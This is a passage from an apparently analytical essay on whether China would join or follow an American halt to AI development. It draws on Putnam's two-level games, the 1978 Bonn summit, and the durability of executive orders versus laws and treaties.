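China's legislature formally ratifies major treaties, but the Communist Party's leaders make the decision. Outsiders know much less about the arguments among these leaders than about those in Washington. Putnam's broad definition of ratification includes anyone who could obstruct a deal, as Japan's military could when Japan considered the London Naval Treaty in 1930. In China that probably includes the armed forces and the security and industrial ministries.

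Leaders who face few domestic checks can accept a wider range of deals, but Putnam thought they gain less in bargaining because they can't convincingly blame opponents at home for refusing concessions. Chinese leaders could partly make up for this by stirring up nationalism. Schelling noted that governments sometimes use public statements to make their citizens unwilling to tolerate concessions. If state media keep calling a slowdown an American plot, Xi will find it more embarrassing to accept one. The foreign ministry's milder answer in September left him more room to agree to a slowdown.

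The Chinese government already has much of what it would need to enforce a limit. The Carnegie Endowment calls China's AI regulations the most extensive and detailed in the world. But officials who accept rules that leave innovation largely intact might still reject a halt. Leicht and Singer suggest that Beijing's position may change as Chinese companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. If so, an accident at a Chinese company might improve the chances of a treaty more than an American halt would.

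Foreign pressure can strengthen people who already want a policy. At a 1978 summit in Bonn, West Germany and Japan agreed to stimulate their economies, and Carter agreed to free American oil prices. Putnam found that a powerful minority in each government had wanted these policies anyway. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, pretended to be reluctant and "let himself be pushed". West Germany and Japan kept their promises more than six months before Carter kept his. They moved first without being exploited, but they did so after agreeing on a deal with an ally.

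An American halt might help Chinese officials who want limits, if any of them are powerful enough to use it, but Washington would have trouble finding out whether any are. Most American officials at Bonn misunderstood what Schmidt was doing, even though they could talk to his government far more freely than American officials can now talk to Xi's.

### A halt that the next president could cancel

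The quickest way to halt American AI development might be an executive order, if the courts accepted it, but a later president could cancel it on the first day in office. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 40% chance that the next president will want to resume. An executive halt then has a 60% chance of surviving, which is below the two thirds that a follower with the assurance payoffs needs. If Congress had passed the halt as a law, and there was a 50% chance that it would agree to repeal the law when the new president wanted to resume, the halt would have an 80% chance of surviving. A clause that let the president waive the law would remove most of that advantage over an executive order.

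If the United States halted alone in early 2027, China would catch up about a year later in Gan's example, well before the next president takes office in January 2029. During that year, Beijing would have more reason to worry that the current president would reverse the halt than that a successor would. The risk from a successor matters more for a joint halt, which would have to last much longer.

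Ratification reduces but doesn't eliminate the risk that a later president will abandon a limit. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 to 2 in 1972, and George W. Bush withdrew from it 30 years later without asking the Senate. Still, a vote like that shows a rival that both Democrats and Republicans accept the limit, which a president's signature alone can't do.

A president could order a six-month halt and ask Congress to make it law before it expired. If Congress agreed, Beijing would have much better evidence that the halt would last. If Congress refused, Beijing would probably conclude that the president couldn't get a treaty approved either, and the United States would have used up six months of its lead.
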